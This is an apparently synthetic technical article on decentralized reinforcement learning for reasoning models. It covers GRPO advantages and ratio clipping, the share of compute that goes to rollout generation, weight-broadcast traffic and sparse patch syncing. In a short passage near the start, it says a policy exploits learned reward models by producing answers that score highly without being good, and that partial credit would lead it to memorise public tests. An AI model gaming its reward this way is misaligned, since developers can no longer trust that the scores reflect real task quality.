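# Decentralized reinforcement learning and rollout generation on untrusted machines

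## How a reasoning model is trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Its developer starts with a model pretrained to predict the next token (a short word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, then trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, each attempt receives a score, and a training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that one model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of training, which gave it no human-written solutions to imitate.

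The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt together with its score is called a rollout. The machines that generate rollouts (rollout workers) can be separate from those that update the weights (the trainer). Decentralized reinforcement learning places the workers far from the trainer, behind slow connections, and in some projects on machines whose operators might send false work. According to *ECHO-2* (2026), which presents a framework for distributed rollouts, most systems still keep both kinds of machine inside one data centre, although the training procedure works the same wherever a rollout comes from.

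### One problem through the loop

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. If a = 7, the only real solution is x = 2, so the correct answer is 2. The trainer's scheduling program sends this problem to a rollout worker, which holds a full copy of the policy. At each position, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token and the worker draws one at random according to those probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same prompt differ. Suppose the worker generates eight attempts, and two end with the answer 2. In the other six, the policy squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and adds up its four roots without checking which of them satisfy the original equation, so it answers 0.

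A program now compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a verifiable reward, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the program instead runs unit tests that the submitted code must pass. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model with help from volunteers' machines, and report in *INTELLECT-2* that they gave no partial credit for code that passed only some tests, because it would have encouraged the policy to memorise the public ones. DeepSeek kept learned reward models (neural networks that estimate how good an answer is) out of its reasoning tasks for a similar reason: over a long run, the policy finds answers that the network scores highly but that aren't good. Verifiable rewards suit a narrower range of subjects. A program can check mathematics, code and some logic puzzles, but for general helpfulness DeepSeek went back to learned reward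 models. Comparing answers also doesn't check the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches 2 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

The scores become advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others for the same problem. The trainer uses them to compute a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move, and updates the weights. The new weights then go back to the workers in a weight broadcast, and the next round begins with a slightly different policy. The old rollouts are then much less useful, because an earlier version of the policy generated them. Workers can keep using old weights while the new ones are on their way, but this introduces some staleness, the number of steps by which the weights used to generate a rollout lag behind those being trained.

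In DeepSeek's run, each round produced 8,192 rollouts, 16 for every question. The trainer split them at random into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights once per batch. Each update is called an optimizer step, and the whole round, including generation and all 16 updates, is called an RL step. The run's 10,400 optimizer steps made up 650 RL steps, which produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later.

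### From scores to advantages

The method that turns scores into updates in most of the work discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where G is the number of rollouts in the group (all those for one prompt), r_i is the reward of rollout i, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example G is 8 and the rewards are two ones and six zeros. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, with division by 8, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

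The rarer an outcome is within a group, the larger its advantage, whether positive or negative. If only one of the eight answers had been right, it would have received +2.65 and the seven failures −0.38 each. If seven had been right, the single failure would have received −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a group degenerate, because it uses its full share of generation but provides no training signal. A problem is therefore useful only while the policy solves it on some attempts and fails on others.

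In the basic version, every token of a rollout has the same advantage. A failed attempt may contain twenty correct lines before its mistake, and the update makes those lines less probable as well as the mistake. This averages out only over many rollouts, because correct lines appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step separately, which requires a trained model to judge the steps.

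GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares a rollout's reward with the prediction of a value model, a second network that is typically about as large as the policy and must be trained alongside it. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of that prediction, which saves the trainer memory and computation. The average is only informative if the group is large enough, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. GRPO therefore shifts some of the work from the trainer to the rollout workers, whose work is easier to distribute across machines.

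### The clipped ratio

After the first optimizer step of a round, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO accounts for the difference, token by token, with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\theta}(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here q is the prompt, o_{i,t} is token number t of rollout i, and o_{i,<t} stands for all the tokens before it. π_θ is the probability that the policy with its present weights θ gives to that token, and π_θold is the probability under the weights that wrote the rollout. A ratio of 1 means that nothing has changed; at 1.2 the token has become a fifth more probable. For every token the trainer then computes

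$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

and adjusts θ to maximise the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the G rollouts of the group and finally over the prompts in the batch. The function clip replaces any ratio below 1 − ε by 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε by 1 + ε, where ε is a small number that the developer picks. D_KL measures how far the policy has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of that penalty (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*).

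*INTELLECT-2* sets ε to 0.2. If a token in one of the two correct rollouts had a probability of 0.50 when the worker wrote it, the advantage of +1.73 makes the expression grow as the trainer raises that probability to 0.60. There the ratio is 1.2, the expression stops growing at about 2.08, and the token no longer contributes to the weight update. For a token in a wrong rollout that also started at 0.50, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.40. These limits restrict how much a batch of old rollouts can change the policy.

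Clipping does not limit the ratio when a token from a wrong rollout has become more probable since the rollout was generated, because the min then picks the unclipped product. If the token was very improbable to begin with, the ratio can reach the hundreds. Jaghouar and colleagues found that this case was a major cause of their training instabilities and capped the ratio at 4. Developers disagree on how tight the clipping should be. The first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used an ε of 10, which leaves only an upper limit of 11, because a ratio of probabilities can never fall to the negative lower limit. That paper's formula also uses one ratio for the whole answer rather than one per token.

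### Reading and writing

A rollout worker does two kinds of computation with very different demands. It first reads the prompt, a step called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel in one pass and store intermediate results for each token (its attention keys and values) in the KV cache. The worker then writes new text, which is called decoding. Each new token depends on all those before it, so the worker has to run the model once per token, and a rollout of 30,000 tokens takes 30,000 sequential runs.

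*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes prefill as often compute-bound and decoding as memory-bound. A rough estimate for the 32-billion-parameter model in *INTELLECT-2* shows why decoding is limited by memory. The model's weights take up 62 gigabytes, and the chip has to fetch nearly all of them from memory to produce one token. This takes about 15 milliseconds at 4 terabytes per second, which is about what five of the HBM3 memory stacks in Ma and Patterson's table supply. The calculation needs roughly two operations per weight, which a chip capable of 10^15 operations per second finishes in about 0.06 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Such a chip generates a single rollout at around 65 tokens a second and takes nearly eight minutes to produce 30,000 tokens. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal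 for a new memory system, finds that decoding with Alibaba's Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times more bytes per operation than prefill does.

The usual remedy is to generate many rollouts at once, so that each read of the weights yields one token for every rollout in the batch. *SPAD* (2025), a design for separate prefill and decoding chips, shows that large batches can shift decoding towards being compute-bound. The shift is incomplete because the rollouts share the weights but each has its own KV cache, which grows with every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the attention part of decoding remains limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size. Rollout generation still suits batching, because no user is waiting for the next word and, in a synchronous run, only the completion time of the whole batch matters. Long rollouts are harder to batch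 efficiently, since they continue after the short ones have finished and the batch has shrunk.

Training resembles prefill because the trainer receives finished text and can process all its tokens in parallel. A machine that only checks a rollout can do the same, which is much faster than generating the rollout.

### Where the loop comes apart

Separating acting from learning predates language models. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, in which several threads on one computer each played a copy of a video game and computed gradients from their own play. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) split these two jobs. Its actors played and sent records of states, actions and rewards to a central learner, which computed all the gradients. Each actor fetched the learner's latest weights before its next stretch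 of play. The learner had usually updated its weights again by the time a record arrived, so IMPALA included a correction for that lag. The larger of its two networks had 1.6 million parameters. At four bytes each, that is 6.4 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the 62 gigabytes above, so distributing new weights required sending far less data than it does today.

Pretraining does not split into rollout generation and training, because its text exists before the run begins. Nearly all the computation goes into computing gradients on that text. In the standard arrangement, each machine computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and all the machines must merge their gradients at each optimizer step before any can continue; otherwise their copies of the model would drift apart. The machines in a reinforcement learning trainer must also merge gradients, which is why the trainer usually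 remains a cluster with fast links, but the rollout workers have no gradients to merge. *AuroraRL* (2026) distinguishes systems that spread ordinary training across regions, which must handle gradient traffic among trainers, from reinforcement learning across regions, which must send new weights from one central optimizer to scattered workers.

"Decentralized" can refer to several arrangements of the loop that differ in who owns the machines and whose model improves. In the most conventional arrangement, a single company trains the model in one of its data centres and generates rollouts in another. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In the paper's test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the trainer ran on 16 GPUs in one data centre and the rollout workers ran on 8 GPUs in a second, where the company had spare chips of a type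 better suited to inference. ByteDance uses the system in production, though the paper does not report how much of that use spans data centres. Because the company controls every machine, no operator has a motive to cheat, and the only difficulty is the distance between the data centres.

*INTELLECT-2* describes a different case, in which anyone may offer a machine as a rollout worker. The system still has one policy and one trainer, which the organisers run. But the workers are untrusted, because an operator might run a smaller model to save money or make up the rollouts. The organisers therefore add validators, which are trusted machines that check submissions before the trainer uses them. ByteDance's success is not evidence that this works, because it doesn't address whether workers are honest.

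Many owners can also each train their own model and exchange finished rollouts. Each owner runs a separate trainer and can use or ignore the rollouts it receives. Nobody broadcasts weights, and no single model combines the whole group's training. The probability ratio becomes harder to interpret because a rollout may come from a different model rather than an earlier version of the one being trained.

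## How much of the computing is rollout generation

Spreading rollout generation over distant machines is only worthwhile if generation makes up a large part of a run's computing. Papers on training systems often state that it dominates, but they use different measures. Operation counts measure how much arithmetic the model requires. GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the time a run occupies them, whether they are busy or idle. Wall-clock time is how long each stage lasts, regardless of the number of chips. Generation can account for a quarter of a run's operations and still take most of its wall-clock time.

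### Counting operations

To process one token, a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with N parameters needs about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Generating a token takes only this forward pass. Training on a token also takes a backward pass, which computes the gradient and costs about twice as much, so *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) puts the total at 6N. The estimate leaves out the part of attention whose cost grows with the length of the text. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds the two stages together for each round of training:

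$$C = 2N\,D_{\mathrm{gen}} + 6N\,D_{\mathrm{train}}$$

Here D_gen is the number of tokens the rollout workers process and D_train the number the trainer uses for updates. If the trainer uses a fraction f of the generated tokens, the ratio of generation to training is

$$\frac{2N\,D_{\mathrm{gen}}}{6N\,f\,D_{\mathrm{gen}}} = \frac{2}{6f}$$

When the trainer uses every rollout once, f is 1 and generation takes 25% of the operations. Generation's share rises to 40% if the trainer discards half the tokens and to 50% if it discards two thirds.

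The fraction can also exceed 1. In agentic training, where the policy acts over many turns and sees the result of each action, some methods split a rollout into one sample per turn. *psRL* (2026) describes these samples as cumulative, meaning that each one includes all the earlier turns. Unless the trainer shares work between samples, it processes the early turns repeatedly, and generation's share of the operations drops below a quarter.

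Trainers often do more than the 6N in the formula. *sGPO* (2026) adds 2N for the frozen reference copy that the KL penalty requires. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer recalculated the probability of each token because the workers' values were not numerically stable, and it repeated the forward pass during the backward pass to save memory. A trainer that does all three, at about 2N each, uses around 12N per token. Generation's share then falls to a seventh if the trainer uses every rollout once. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model saves little, because the calculation still runs through the frozen weights. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) assumes that such an update still takes at least 85% of the compute of a full one.

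Jaghouar and colleagues nevertheless report that INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as many operations for inference as for training, a ratio they later round to 4. Under the simple formula, a ratio of 4.5 implies that f, the share of generated tokens the trainer used, was 7.4%, or one token in 13.5. If training took 12N operations per token, f would be 3.7%, or one token in 27. They name data filtering as a key reason for the shift towards inference, but they don't give their counting method or the number of rollouts they discarded.

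### Discarded groups

Because groups with equal scores give no training signal, INTELLECT-2's trainer waited for a full batch of rollouts with non-zero advantages, while the workers continued to generate. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and its G attempts are independent, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

$$P = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Gholipour and colleagues calculate that P, the probability that all attempts in a group get the same result, is about 0.43 for groups of eight when the policy solves the problem 90% of the time, and 0.66 when it solves it 95% of the time. The workers must generate 1/(1 − P) groups on average for each one the trainer keeps, which is about 1.8 groups at a 90% success rate and 3 at 95%. Larger groups are discarded less often because they are more likely to contain both successes and failures. With 16 attempts and a 95% success rate, P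 falls to 0.44.

INTELLECT-2 used groups of 16 rollouts and trained once on each of 4,096 rollouts per RL step. An f of 7.4% would mean that the workers generated about 55,000 rollouts per step. If all the problems were equally difficult, the policy would have to solve them more than 99.5% or less than 0.5% of the time for so many groups to be discarded because all their rollouts scored the same. Real problem sets vary in difficulty, and one made up mostly of trivial and hopeless problems could have the same effect. The developers had already used a 7-billion-parameter model to remove problems that were too easy or too hard, but many of the rest may still have been trivial for their much stronger 32-billion-parameter policy.

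Other projects report much less waste. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also discards groups whose rollouts all get the same score and replaces them, a procedure called dynamic sampling. Both *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, report that DAPO generates three times as many rollouts as the trainer uses. That makes f one third and the ratio 1, far below 4.5.

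INTELLECT-2's rewards are another reason to doubt that the filter discarded many groups. The developers requested a certain length of reasoning and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token by which a rollout missed it. Two correct rollouts that overshoot by 1,000 and 2,000 tokens therefore differ in reward by 0.3, and a whole group will rarely have exactly equal rewards. The filter could discard many groups only if it considered correctness alone, and the paper doesn't specify whether it did. Rollouts that were outdated or failed validation were also wasted, again in unknown numbers.

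### Time and idle chips

Generation's share is much larger when measured by time. *RollPacker* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and tasks scored by another language model, using 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs, and found that rollouts took about 70% of the time in each step. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model. Both allowed responses of up to about 16,000 tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models, found that generation dominated both time and energy use in their reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

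Generation uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly, as comparing these shares with the operation count shows. If the same chips do both jobs and the trainer uses each rollout once, generation needs a third as many operations as training. If generation takes 70% of the time, the chips therefore calculate at most a seventh as fast during generation as during training. If it takes 91%, the limit is about a thirtieth. Much of this gap comes from decoding's dependence on memory bandwidth. The rest comes from waiting, because a synchronous run can't start its update until the longest rollout is finished, and *RollPacker* found that chips with short responses quickly fell idle.

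This suggests another explanation for the INTELLECT-2 ratio. A common way to estimate operations is to multiply chip-hours by the chip's peak speed, which counts idle arithmetic units as if they were working. With no discards, this estimate gives a ratio of 4.5 if the trainer's fraction of peak speed is 13.5 times the workers', for example 40% against 3%. The factor of 13.5 is between the factors of 7 and 30 just derived. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists specifications for two Nvidia models, in which the H800 has 6.7 times the peak speed of the H20 but slightly less memory bandwidth. An hour of decoding on an H800 therefore counts as 6.7 times as many operations as an hour on an H20, even if the H20 generates more tokens.

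The most likely explanation is that some rollouts were discarded and that computing was counted at the hardware's peak speed. If the workers generated three times what the trainer used, a 4.5-fold gap in utilisation would be enough to explain the figure. Nothing in the INTELLECT-2 paper confirms this, so its figure is better evidence that the workers used most of the hardware than that they performed most of the arithmetic. The difference matters for laws that count operations.

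When workers and trainer run at the same time on separate chips, GPU-hours are more informative than each stage's duration. *Olmo 3* reports using 20 eight-GPU machines for inference and 8 for training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a ratio of 2.5. The trainer spent 75% of the time waiting for data, and allowing for this, the developers estimate that inference used about five times as much compute as training. If the inference machines had never been idle, the ratio would have been 10, so the estimate implies that they were busy about half the time. For another run, the developers give a ratio of 14. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a more even split in one stage, with 16 GPUs for rollouts and 8 for training.

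### Longer reasoning and agentic tasks

Long rollouts raise generation's share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues measured production-style tasks and found that rollouts took 49% of the average step, and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. The share can change within a run because responses often lengthen as the policy learns. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports that the median rollout in a software-engineering run with one of Alibaba's Qwen models grew from 23,000 tokens at the first step to about 29,000 at the fifth, then levelled off.

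Generation time also depends on the number of attempts. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, found that generation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts and took at least half of the total time. Harder problems therefore take longer when the policy needs extra attempts to produce a success. The extra time is smaller if many machines share the work. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* used 64 GPUs to generate rollouts in parallel, and notes that generation would take a larger part of each step with fewer generation engines or a model too large for one GPU.

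Agentic tasks can raise or lower the share of computing that goes to rollouts. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and gave rollouts four times as many GPUs as training. Rollouts still took 81.8% of the time. If the two stages ran one after the other, rollouts used roughly 18 GPU-hours for every GPU-hour of training.

Gao and colleagues trained a model of the same size and family on SWE-bench with 32 GPUs, and generation took only 54% of a 366-second step. Training took 23%, and starting the software environments in which the policy works took another 15%. The figures differ partly because *PEARL* measures the whole rollout, including interaction with the environment, while Gao and colleagues measure the time the model spends writing separately. Environment failures, which they saw about once in ten steps, raised the average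 step to 513 seconds. In those steps, starting environments took 78% of the rollout time. That work runs on ordinary processors, so it adds GPU-hours through waiting but almost no GPU operations.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) used 192 GPUs for five days, or about 23,000 GPU-hours, to train a model to operate a computer, and 512 GPUs for the same time to train a larger one. Rollouts accounted for most of the computing, while the trainer was comparatively idle as it waited for attempts to finish. At the low end, *T2SPO* (2026) measured generation at 45% of the training step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a simulated shopping site. Estimating states and preparing context for its own training method took another 21%; without that work, generation's share would be 57%.

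### Making rollouts cheaper

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic units that ordinary decoding leaves idle. A fast drafting method proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them in one parallel pass instead of running once for each. The exact form of speculative decoding doesn't change the output probabilities. The drafts can come from earlier rollouts or from a smaller model; *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses a lower-precision copy of the policy. Speculative decoding can shorten generation but increase the operation count, because work on rejected tokens is wasted. It also needs idle capacity. *WAR* (2026) found large gains for a 32-billion-parameter model at small batch sizes, but at large ones the GPU was already busy and speculation slowed generation.

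Avoiding uninformative problems saves both time and operations. Dynamic sampling identifies an equal-score group only after generating its rollouts, whereas other methods predict which problems will produce one. GRESO, described by Gholipour and colleagues, uses each problem's past rewards to decide whether to skip it. It needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts, with almost the same final score (61.5 against 61.3). However, p changes as the policy learns, so relying on old rewards can exclude a problem that has become useful.

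Developers can also limit the length of attempts. DeepScaleR started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it to 16,000 and then 24,000. This took about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 if it had used the full length throughout. ESPO saves more than 20% of the tokens by stopping attempts that look likely to fail. Stopping the same proportion at random gave a score of 42.4% on the 2024 AIME instead of 46.3%, so the choice of attempts mattered. However, 2.7% of ESPO's stops cut off an attempt that would have succeeded.

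Reuse lets a rollout contribute to more than one update. POPO replaces equal-score groups with stored rollouts, and it matched the results of methods that generate new replacements while using roughly 30% of their rollout budget. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, saves unfinished attempts and continues them in a later step. Both methods reduce generation but increase staleness, because they bring older text into training. The savings from different techniques don't simply multiply, because better scheduling, early stopping and speculative decoding all reduce the same wait for long rollouts.

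A higher generation share can be an advantage. PODS generates a large batch of rollouts and trains only on the subset with the most varied rewards, which reduces the trainer's work and raises generation's share. Jaghouar and colleagues welcomed the extra generation that their filter required because it let them use more volunteer machines. A project with many scattered workers and a small trainer can finish sooner with a recipe that uses more operations in total.

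## What has to cross the network, compared with pretraining

A distant machine can contribute only if its connection can carry the data that training requires. The table compares the weights and rollouts that cross the network in distributed reinforcement learning with the gradients that machines exchange in standard data-parallel pretraining. All figures are for a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of INTELLECT-2.

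| Traffic | Size of one transfer | How often | Total over eight optimizer steps | Who waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients in data-parallel pretraining (FP32) | 128 GB per machine | Every optimizer step | 1,024 GB per machine | Every machine |
| Weight broadcast in reinforcement learning (BF16) | 62 GB per worker | Every RL step | 62 GB per worker | Trainer and workers in a synchronous run; nobody if the workers continue with old weights |
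| Rollouts sent back | About 0.1 GB from all workers together | Every RL step | About 0.1 GB | The trainer, if its next batch is incomplete |

FP32 and BF16 are number formats that use four and two bytes per value, respectively. The 128 GB figure comes from *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) and is the size of 32 billion gradient values at four bytes each. The broadcast figure comes from INTELLECT-2, where each RL step contained eight optimizer steps.

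The rollout figure is an estimate. INTELLECT-2's trainer used 4,096 rollouts per RL step, and the target lengths in its main run averaged 6,000 tokens. At four bytes per token, that is 98 MB per step. Discarded rollouts add to the traffic. The run's reported inference ratio might imply 55,000 rollouts per step, but those would still total only 1.3 GB.

### Frequency and waiting

INTELLECT-2's broadcast took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. At that speed, one exchange of FP32 gradients would take 29 minutes, and eight exchanges would take almost four hours. Using BF16 gradients would halve these times. Sending the rollouts at the same speed would take little more than a second.

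The time spent waiting for transfers matters as much as the amount of data sent. Data-parallel pretraining pauses for every exchange of gradients, and reinforcement learning can pause for transfers too. *WeightBridge* (2026), which presents a software library for transferring weights, describes a fully synchronous mode in which both the trainer and the workers stop until the new weights are in place. In an asynchronous run, the transfer causes a delay only if it takes longer than the computation.

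Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training*, timed updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with eight workers, each of which needed 139.5 MB of new weights after every update. Computation took about 15 seconds per update, and the transfer took about 18 seconds at 62.5 megabits per second. An update took 33.1 seconds when the two happened in turn, but only 17.9 seconds, the length of the transfer alone, when the workers could run one update behind. They limited the speed of links inside one cluster, so the test left out the delays and lost data of a real long-distance connection.

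The broadcast also depends on the number of workers, because each one needs its own copy. In another test by Li and colleagues, all the workers shared the trainer's one-gigabit-per-second connection. An update took 21.4 seconds with four workers but 24.6 seconds with eight, because sending the extra copies took more time than the extra workers saved. Relay servers, as in INTELLECT-2, or forwarding between workers, as in ECHO-2, reduce the load on the trainer's connection, but each worker still has to download a copy. Rollout traffic depends on the batch size, not on how many workers share the generation.

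Participants in pretraining can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, each participant takes H optimizer steps alone and then sends the others a pseudo-gradient, the difference between its starting and final weights. A second optimizer applies the average pseudo-gradient to the shared weights, and everyone continues from the result.

DiLoCo reduces the 128 GB per optimizer step to 128/H GB. INTELLECT-2's broadcast averages 7.75 GB per optimizer step, so DiLoCo sends less once H reaches 17. Volume alone therefore doesn't make reinforcement learning easier to distribute than pretraining, at least while the broadcast contains every weight. A more lasting difference is that a DiLoCo participant has to train the whole model, while a rollout worker only has to run it. In DiLoCo's standard form, the merge also waits for every participant, whereas if a rollout worker disconnects, another can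 generate the missing rollouts.

### Why most weights look unchanged

Most of the 62 GB in a full broadcast repeats what the workers already have. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems, for 400 optimizer steps each, and compared the BF16 weights before and after each step. On average, about 99% of the weights were identical to the last bit. About 99% of the gradient values were non-zero, so sparse gradients can't explain this.

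The cause is rounding. In the usual set-up, the trainer keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and rounds it to BF16 whenever it runs the model. BF16 can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight w in the middle of its rounding interval has to move by roughly |w|/256 before its BF16 value changes. (The exact distance is between |w|/512 and |w|/256, depending on where w lies between the two powers of two.)

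The size of the movement depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. The result is normally close to 1 or smaller, so a weight moves by about the learning rate η at most, whether its gradients are large or small. One optimizer step is therefore likely to change a BF16 value only if

$$\eta \gtrsim \frac{|w|}{256}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad |w| \lesssim 256\,\eta$$

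The learning rate in these runs was 3 × 10⁻⁶, which puts the limit at about 0.00077. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models were larger than that. A weight of 0.01, a typical size, would have to move by about 0.00004, or 13 times the learning rate, to cross a rounding boundary. The FP32 master copy accumulates smaller updates until the weight crosses that boundary, so they aren't lost.

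This argument explains only part of the 99%. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight that moved by the full learning rate in the same direction every time would change its BF16 value once every 20 optimizer steps, and about 5% of such weights would change at any one step. The measured share is much lower, which suggests that successive gradients often point in opposite directions and cancel out in Adam's running average. Miahi and Belilovsky also mention this cancellation.

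Larger models show the same pattern. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 98% of BF16 weights stayed the same between broadcasts in four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the share was between 99.3% and 99.4% for all five versions of reinforcement learning tested, including an asynchronous and an agentic one. *AReaL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 2% of weights changed from one version of the model to the next, in tests of two Qwen models on four tasks.

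The changes are scattered through the model, so the trainer can't leave some layers out of a broadcast. In the 30-billion-parameter model, more than 94% of the tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) contained at least one changed value. That model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its experts for any given token, but 98% of the expert tensors still changed at every one of ten successive broadcasts.

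Pretraining benefits much less from rounding because, according to Miahi and Belilovsky, its learning rates are 100 to 1,000 times higher. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the limit of 256η rises to 0.077, which is larger than at least 95% of the weights in each of their five models. Most weights could then change within a few optimizer steps. Reinforcement learning can't use such high rates. In their tests, training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

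### Sending a patch

Miahi and Belilovsky used this observation to build PULSESync, which sends the workers only the values that changed. The trainer keeps the previous BF16 version in ordinary memory and compares it with the new one bit by bit. Wherever they differ, it records the position and the new value. It sorts the positions and stores the distance from each to the next, because the distances are small enough to fit in one or two bytes. A general-purpose compression program then shrinks the result, called a patch.

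The worker decompresses the patch, adds up the distances to recover the positions, and overwrites its old values with the new ones. Its weights then match the trainer's exactly. If the patch contained the differences between old and new weights instead, the worker would have to add them, and rounding errors could build up over many patches. Each patch also carries a hash, a short fingerprint of the complete new weights, which the worker compares with the hash of its own copy.

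A full BF16 copy of a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 GB. If 1% of the weights change, the patch carries 70 million new values, or 140 MB at two bytes each. Recording which weights changed adds to this, and compression reduces it. Miahi and Belilovsky use 140 MB as their reference size, a hundredfold reduction. Their compression tests gave an average reduction of 79-fold, which would mean a patch of nearly 180 MB.

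They also calculated the connection speed needed to keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time if the machines stopped for each transfer and computed for 50 seconds in between. Sending full copies would require about 20 gigabits per second, and sending patches would require about 0.2.

Miahi and Belilovsky ran a live test on grail, a platform where anonymous volunteers generate rollouts over the public internet. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on programming, three times each. The trainer ran on a single Nvidia B200 GPU, with a connection of about 400 megabits per second to the workers. The workers fetched new weights about every six minutes, after up to eight optimizer steps. The patches averaged 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than a full copy. This reduction was larger than in the compression tests, probably because the learning rate was a third as high.

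A worker needed about 4 seconds to download, apply and check a patch, compared with 280 seconds to download the full model. All the hashes matched, which is the best evidence that the patches work, because identical weights can't make the rollouts worse. Accuracy also rose by about 50 percentage points on both tasks, which shows that the whole system can train a model.

With the same hundredfold reduction, INTELLECT-2's 62 GB broadcast would shrink to about 0.6 GB and take around eight seconds to send at 590 megabits per second. This estimate extrapolates from a live test with much smaller models. The patch might be twice as large, because it would cover eight optimizer steps, and up to 2% of the weights changed over that many steps in the controlled measurements. But INTELLECT-2's learning rate was ten times lower than in those measurements, which should make its patches smaller.

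### When patches save less

The saving depends on the number format. Hu and colleagues found that 0.61% of a model's values changed between broadcasts in BF16, 2.4% in FP16 (another two-byte format, with finer steps) and 0.07% in the one-byte format FP8. In FP32, more than 99% changed, so a worker that needed FP32 weights would gain almost nothing from a patch. Miahi and Belilovsky tested only Adam-type optimizers and warn that their result may not hold for others, such as Muon.

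A worker also can't use a patch unless it has the preceding version, so PULSESync publishes a full copy every 50 versions. A new worker downloads the latest full copy, which is 14 GB, and every patch since then. There can be up to 49 patches of 108 MB each, which add 5.3 GB. A worker that has missed a version follows the same procedure, and one that applied nine patches after the full copy took 315 seconds. The system stores the latest 100 patches, so such a worker could in principle apply only the ones it missed, but the published procedure starts again from a full copy.

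These transfers matter most when volunteers come and go. Downloading the first full copy of a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 21 minutes at 400 megabits per second, and a worker that leaves soon afterwards may have contributed little.

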